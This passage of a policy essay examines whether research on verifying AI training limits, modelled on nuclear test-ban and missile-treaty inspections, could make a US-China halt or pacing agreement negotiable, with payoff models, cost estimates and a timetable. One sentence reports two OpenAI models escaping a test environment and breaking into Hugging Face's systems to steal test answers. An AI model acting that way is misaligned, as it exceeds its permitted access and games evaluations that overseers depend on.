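Inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States needed to check that a Soviet factory was not making a banned type of missile, but the factory also made permitted ones. American engineers devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

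### Chips that neither side trusts

A missile sensor is simple enough for both sides to take apart. Checking AI computations requires computer chips, and a modern chip has billions of transistors that nobody can easily inspect. The operator may fear that a monitoring chip supplied by the verifier secretly transmits data, while the verifier may fear that one supplied by the operator produces false reports.

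The working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a system for two sides that each distrust every chip they did not make at home. Both sides have to trust only simple, non-computing parts that both can inspect, such as components that split or block a signal. Each side processes the evidence on its own chips, and the two compare results. If the calculation is exactly repeatable, a false report or a hidden message should show up as a mismatch. To escape notice, an attacker would have to fool several independent machines every time.

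A mismatch can also come from a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. The draft therefore calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, that reveals information step by step until both sides know whether the cause was a fault or cheating. It does not yet specify the steps.

The system protects the data better than it protects the building. It needs cameras or guards, a record of everyone who enters and what they touch, and sensors for suspicious radio signals or sounds. The draft also calls for the system to detect forbidden uses of permitted models, which means analysing what people ask them. A treaty that banned only training could use a much narrower check.

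### What exists and what is still on paper

Baker thinks nuclear treaties give grounds for optimism about the guards and visitors. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union also told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Both allowed foreign inspectors and equipment near secret technology. Baker concludes that secrecy would be no harder to manage for AI if researchers first develop secure, privacy-preserving ways to check chips. The table shows how much progress they have made.

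| Method | How it protects secrets | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections of missile sites | Rules on where inspectors go and when | Used under several treaties from 1987 |
| Sensor for missiles leaving a factory | Hides details of permitted missiles | Devised for the 1987 treaty |
| Electrical sensor on a chip | Records current instead of data | Tested on single chips |
| Repeating reported computations | Sealed facility reveals only the result | Software tested; Amodo is building a pilot on one rack |
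| Hashes of all network traffic | Data stay with the owner | Design |
| Complete system without shared trusted chips | Each side relies on its own chips | Working draft |

The working draft includes the option of replacing the sealed facility with zero-knowledge proofs once they are good enough. These are mathematical proofs that show a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

The nuclear methods in the table took a long time to win acceptance. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere". American officials later decided they could not accept their own proposal, because it would give Soviet inspectors the same access to American factories. The 1987 treaty allowed less access and ended the inspections after a set period. Later treaties extended inspections to long-range missiles. The last of them, New START, expired on 5 February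 2026, and the two countries that set the precedent for admitting inspectors no longer follow it. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) describes New START as the final binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces.

### Military data centres

None of these devices helps at a site that inspectors cannot enter. A test ban needs no exemption for secret bases, because seismic waves from an explosion leave a secret base as easily as any other place. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably want to keep foreign inspectors out of their data centres, and would have better reasons than a commercial company.

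The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran left such a gap. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and uranium enrichment plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that access to the bases would have helped the United States choose targets for an attack, and that imperfect monitoring may be enough to support a deal. The gap was also tolerable because explosives are useless for a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, which inspectors were tracking elsewhere.

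An exempt data centre would be a more serious gap, because it would already contain nearly everything a banned run needs. One with 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within a month. Governments could instead exempt a fixed number of chips, rather than whole sites, and track them from the factory. An allowance of 100 H100s would let each side secretly complete about one banned run a year. With only 16, a single run would take five years, but that might be too few chips for the work the military wanted to protect.

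## Whether verification research could make a halt negotiable

The argument from the test ban assumes that governments avoid an AI halt because they could not tell whether a rival was complying. If so, research on inspecting data centres should bring an agreement closer. But governments may mainly want to stay ahead, in which case the resulting tools could go unused for years.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

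The United States and China declared in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and then held no official AI talks for about two years. President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart them. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials wanted a joint working group whose members would have technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. That group would have been the closest AI counterpart to the 1958 experts' conference. After many delays, officials instead planned to include AI in a meeting on trade and other issues.

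In September the two leaders set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls it AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes exchanges on how to test models before release, but no commitment to slow development. Two days before the leaders met again in November, public statements still did not include who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

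Trump and Xi held that meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that both thought AI should have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement as covering first "any military decisions" and then "major military actions".

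Neither country could easily check whether the other kept this promise, because a human's approval of a military decision leaves no trace that an outsider can see. The leaders made it anyway, presumably because they gave up little by making it. So countries can reach some AI agreements without verification. Verification matters more for a halt, because a government that kept its word while its rival cheated could lose a great deal.

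### Why nobody slows down

Trump has given other reasons for rejecting limits. In September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed strong regulation of AI and added, "Frankly, I won't allow that." Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

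None of these statements mentions the difficulty of catching a cheater. Taken at face value, they put Trump close to the Reagan administration, which opposed tighter limits on nuclear testing no matter how well anyone could monitor them.

In Shenzhen, Xi publicly asked for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and in July he called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These statements are hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that China also wants to leave AI where it is. But coordinating on safety is a much smaller step than stopping development.

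Distrust may still be a reason for wanting a lead, since a government sure that its rival would stop would have less need to stay ahead. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks as vulnerable to worries about intent, access and verification. American policy gives China one such worry. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. The Chinese government might well see an international limit on computing as another way of holding it back.

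AI companies face a similar problem with one another, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two companies each earn 3 a month if both slow down and 1 if both race, but if only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn less than if both had slowed down.

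Verification can change this if the companies respond to what it reveals. Suppose they agree to slow down for ten months, and each will start racing once it catches the other cheating. A company that keeps the agreement earns 30. One that cheats for m months before its rival finds out earns

4m + (10 − m) = 3m + 10

which is more than 30 only if the cheating goes unnoticed for at least seven months. Inspectors who reliably caught cheats within six months would make the agreement worth keeping.

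The calculation fails if a short lead is decisive. If three months of secret work gave the cheater a permanent advantage, it would not matter that inspectors found out in the sixth month. Leaders who believe this will demand much faster verification. With 1,000 chips, a training run at the limit set by MIRI's draft treaty takes only a month.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

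*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Mowshowitz, reports 1,224 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. By the end of a first-day count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. Senior people signed at a higher rate. Mowshowitz notes that hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI signed, so not all the rivals who would have to slow down together were represented.

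The statement appeared soon after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. A company can evidently stop by itself for a while after a bad enough incident. Experts in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, think no single company can credibly go further, because it would lose ground to less careful rivals.

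This is the best support for the premise that doubt about compliance holds back an AI agreement. Many of the people who would have to slow down cite competition and missing tools as the obstacles. But they did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and some might refuse when the time came.

Pacing is also a different goal from a halt, and in one way harder to verify. Amodo lists three claims that a verifier might check: that certain chips run only inference, that a company is using a particular model that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. Verifying a halt that left existing models running would depend mostly on checking the first claim. Verifying pacing would probably require checking the third as well, so inspectors would have to examine training that the agreement allows. Tools good enough for pacing would cover much of what a halt requires.

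The 1959 seismology programme began under better political conditions. The United States was already negotiating a test ban when it started Project Vela, and the government itself wanted to know what it could monitor. In 2026 employees were asking for research to support an agreement that the President did not want.

### Would better tools change leaders' minds?

Specialists in AI verification disagree about this too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, initiated the field's first workshop, which about 40 of them attended in Berkeley. They mostly agreed on what a first working system should look like but, Cankaya reports, disagreed on how far a finished, well-tested system would change political leaders' choices.

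Those who expected verification research to have a large effect pointed out that many people who favour rapid AI development also consider it reckless. These people usually justify continuing by saying that a rival would not stop. If each side could verify that the other had stopped, that justification would no longer hold, and anyone who still wanted to race would need a different one.

Others thought that governments currently judge the benefits of rapid development to be worth the risks, and that being able to verify a halt would not by itself change this. Trump's statements fit this view, as does the history of test bans between 1974 and 1982, when the American government became less willing to accept a ban even as monitoring improved.

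The two camps may be describing different people. Better tools should persuade a leader who wants to stop but fears being cheated, but not one who wants to win. A leader can also move from one group to the other, and an accident is a likely cause. The Trump administration opposes strong regulation, but in the two months before the July statement it restricted the release of several frontier models, and Anthropic had to suspend two of them entirely for several weeks. These restrictions limited who could use finished models and did not cover training, but they suggest that the administration will accept restrictions when it sees a threat to national security.

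### Permanent second place

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that the main obstacle is that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that limits both countries.

This changes what verification can be expected to do. In the test for accepting a treaty, B > q × L, the benefit B has to exceed the chance of undetected cheating, q, times the resulting loss, L. The benefit depends on what would happen otherwise:

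B = D − N

Here D is what a country gets from a deal that both sides keep, and N is what it expects with no deal. Suppose that for China D is 4 and N is 6, because it hopes to catch up. B is then −2, so even perfect inspections would not make the treaty worth signing. If the United States could credibly reduce N to 3, B would rise to 1. With L at 10, China would then sign if q were below 10%.

In this example, a deal needs both pressure and verification. Pressure makes China want a deal, and verification then has to keep the risk of being cheated below 10%. Verification also has to be strong enough to satisfy the United States, because a country that signs under threat has more reason to cheat.

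Export controls on chips are an obvious way to apply such pressure, but they could become less effective. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. If China builds its own in large numbers, the United States will lose much of its leverage, and verifiers will lose the sales and factory records that make Nvidia's chips comparatively easy to trace.

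Another approach is to raise D by offering China better terms. If both countries could train models as capable as today's best, but no more capable, China could catch up before it had to stop. MIRI's much lower limit would largely preserve the current gap, since existing models could keep running and neither country could legally train new ones as capable for years. But if China caught up, the United States would lose the lead that Bessent calls its best defence, and better verification instruments won't settle that dispute.

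### Research as a substitute for a decision

People who want a halt have some reason to be wary of a large research programme, because a government can always say that the tools need another year. In the test-ban talks, Kuznetsov feared that gathering more evidence would cause delay, and Gaffney later welcomed such delay.

In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI makes a related complaint, calling the July statement "softpedaling" and objecting that phrases such as "develop security measures" make superintelligent AI sound like a problem that ordinary precautions can handle. Mowshowitz agrees that the statement is milder than the situation warrants but defends the compromise. Because the statement asks only for preparation, people could sign it without agreeing on whether or when to slow down.

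The request for verification tools has not so far kept company leaders from also asking for a slowdown. Goldstein and Salib write that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower frontier AI development since the request was made. But these calls do not commit the companies to slowing down, and a government could still use unfinished verification research as an excuse to delay a halt.

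If governments decided before the trials what result they would accept, opponents of a halt would find it harder to raise the standard afterwards, as opponents of a test ban did for detecting Soviet nuclear tests. Governments could specify, for example, that a system must catch nine in ten training runs of a given size within a week and raise no more than one false alarm per data centre a year. Opponents could still demand more later, but everyone would see them doing it. Amodo says that companies and governments have yet to tell engineers which claims matter most, so research teams are partly guessing what a treaty would need.

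### Research with Chinese scientists

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its 12 authors, who come from the United States, China and elsewhere, think verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. They examine how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust.

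Shih and colleagues, who do not propose a halt, write that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, and discussions with governments and industry. Their work is at a much earlier stage than the trials the Group of Scientific Experts ran.

Even so, this is a better start than seismologists made in 1959, when they split along national lines. Participants at the Berkeley workshop had found that China had practically no research community working on verification for AI treaties. The new paper shows that some Chinese researchers are at least willing to put their names to a paper on the subject.

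Chinese officials will have reason to look closely at who paid for the verification tools and why. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, for example, sought designs that could verify a treaty between the United States and China but also help enforce American export controls against China. One was a chip that slows down or loses key functions unless it regularly receives a new licence. Such a chip would be useful for enforcing a treaty, but one country could also use it to throttle another's computing. Serving both purposes makes it easier for this research to attract American funding, but harder for it to win Chinese trust. Seismometers did not raise the same fear because they could not be used to stop a nuclear test.

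### Current funding and Project Vela

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, expected to award a total of $2 million to $10 million through this now-closed call. Project Vela and related seismology cost about $200 million a year in today's money, so even $10 million would have funded less than three weeks of that work.

Longview wanted prototypes that engineers could use within one to five years, preferably on existing chips. It also wanted tamper-resistant enclosures and teams that would try to break the results. It was willing to pay someone to plan a larger programme on tamper resistance, perhaps at DARPA, the agency that ran Vela.

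One of the prototypes would locate a chip by timing its answers, much as seismologists locate an earthquake from the arrival times of its waves. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a reply after t milliseconds means that the chip is at most

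200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres

away. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 km. A cheat can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer without placing something that can answer for the chip close to the server. A verifier could use this to check that declared chips have not moved abroad. It would not find chips that nobody had declared.

Governments seem to be contributing little. A government-funded team is attacking the equipment at Lucid Computing's test site, but that is very far from a national programme.

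The funding gap overstates the gap in what researchers can do, because experiments on AI chips cost much less than nuclear explosions and a worldwide network of seismic stations. Buying 1,000 H100s at 2025 prices would cost about $31 million, more than three times the largest amount that Longview expected to award. But if an H100 rents for $2 an hour, renting 1,000 for 29 days, long enough to reach MIRI's limit, would cost about $1.4 million, which a philanthropist could pay. It would be harder to find a data centre owner willing to let outside researchers attach devices to the cables.

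Skilled people are also scarce. Cankaya writes that one person with the right skills can still make a noticeable difference, which shows how few people work in the field. Vela had to pay for training seismologists, and even with more money, AI verification would need time to develop experienced engineers.

### Two years, five years or eighteen

The Group of Scientific Experts worked for 18 years before governments began to negotiate the 1996 treaty. AI researchers probably have much less time. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the July signers, wrote that many experts think an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, is plausible within the next two years. Harack and colleagues estimated that checking rules on data-centre computing would take five years of serious effort.

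How much these differences matter depends on when leaders come to want a halt. Suppose the chance that they do is h each year, if they have not already. The chance that a research programme lasting t years finishes first is

(1 − h)<sup>t</sup>

| Chance each year that leaders come to want a halt | One-year programme finishes first | Two-year | Five-year | Eighteen-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% | 15% |
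| 20% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% | Almost never |

The values of h are only illustrative. If h is 20% a year, a five-year programme would be ready in time in a third of cases, and a partial system that took two years would be ready in nearly two-thirds. When time is short, it is therefore better to build a crude system early than to wait for an excellent one, provided that leaders would accept the crude one.

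Verification research would still be useful if it finished after a halt began, because it could allow data centres that the halt had switched off to run existing models again. But keeping them off until then would be so expensive that governments might refuse a halt they would have accepted with better verification tools.

Some of the work can move quickly. In 1986 American scientists had a seismic station running in Kazakhstan six weeks after the agreement, partly because seismometers already existed. Cankaya reports that engineers can build small but fairly realistic demonstrations of AI monitoring from parts already on sale. AI may also speed up the programming and analysis, but it can't do much to shorten the time governments take to grant access to a building.

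The weakest part of the case for AI verification research is therefore the claim that it would produce results soon enough. If Wolfe's experts are right, a programme as slow as Vela would come too late. A faster programme might be in time, but only if its first results were useful by themselves.

### What a comparable programme would contain

Baker's study of nuclear verification recommends developing secure and affordable ways to check AI hardware without revealing the owner's secrets, assuming that inspectors get access. It also recommends building an incomplete verification system in advance, with the legal powers and precedents needed to close its gaps quickly once leaders want to.

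The first preparation calls for test sites much larger than today's. The sites should also run ordinary commercial work, because researchers still know little about false alarms on busy chips. The H200 is a good chip for a first joint trial, since China can legally buy it and researchers have already tested monitors on it. But China buys few H200s, so the programme would also have to test its methods on Chinese chips.

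The people who attack the equipment should not work for the people who built it. Longview suggests hiring dedicated teams, holding contests between selected teams or opening a contest to everyone. Dedicated teams could receive the full design and work on it for months, which is closer to what a state would do. An open contest might turn up ideas that no selected team would think of. Longview expects that hardware protections could not stop a country willing to cheat openly. It expects them to be most useful against a country that wanted to cheat without being caught, and a halt would depend on deterring such a country.

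A joint trial would then show whether two governments that distrust each other reach the same conclusion. American and Chinese teams could bring their own equipment to one data centre, perhaps in a third country, where a neutral operator ran publicly available models and secretly trained others at random times. Each team would report when it thought training had taken place, and the operator would reveal the actual times. Neither country would expose its best models, just as the Group of Scientific Experts avoided military secrets by practising mostly on earthquakes.

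The partial system is the part most likely to need a government. It could begin with a register of large data centres, power meters at a few of them and regular inspections at sites whose owners volunteer. Governments would have to pass laws allowing inspectors to enter the other sites in an emergency, and keep people and equipment in reserve. If one crew needs two weeks to fit monitoring equipment at a data centre, it can finish eight in the 120 days that MIRI's draft gives governments to list their clusters. Covering the world's 500 or so data centres above 10 megawatts in that time would take 63 crews, each with equipment already in storage.

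A five-year timetable might look like this:

| Time | Work | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Governments say which claims matter and what errors they would accept; researchers test existing methods on about 1,000 rented chips | Whether results from single chips hold for a run of realistic size |
| Second year | American and Chinese teams hold a first joint trial; a few companies accept monitoring | Whether both sides reach the same conclusions |
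| Third to fifth year | Engineers fix the weaknesses that attackers find and adapt the equipment to Chinese chips; governments train crews and practise emergency inspections | Whether a small system can grow within months |

Researchers and donors could do most of the first year's work without any government, though governments would need to decide what errors a treaty could tolerate. They could also hold a small joint trial if both countries let the scientists travel and share the data. Much of the third stage depends on governments, because only they can give an inspector the right to enter a building without the owner's consent.
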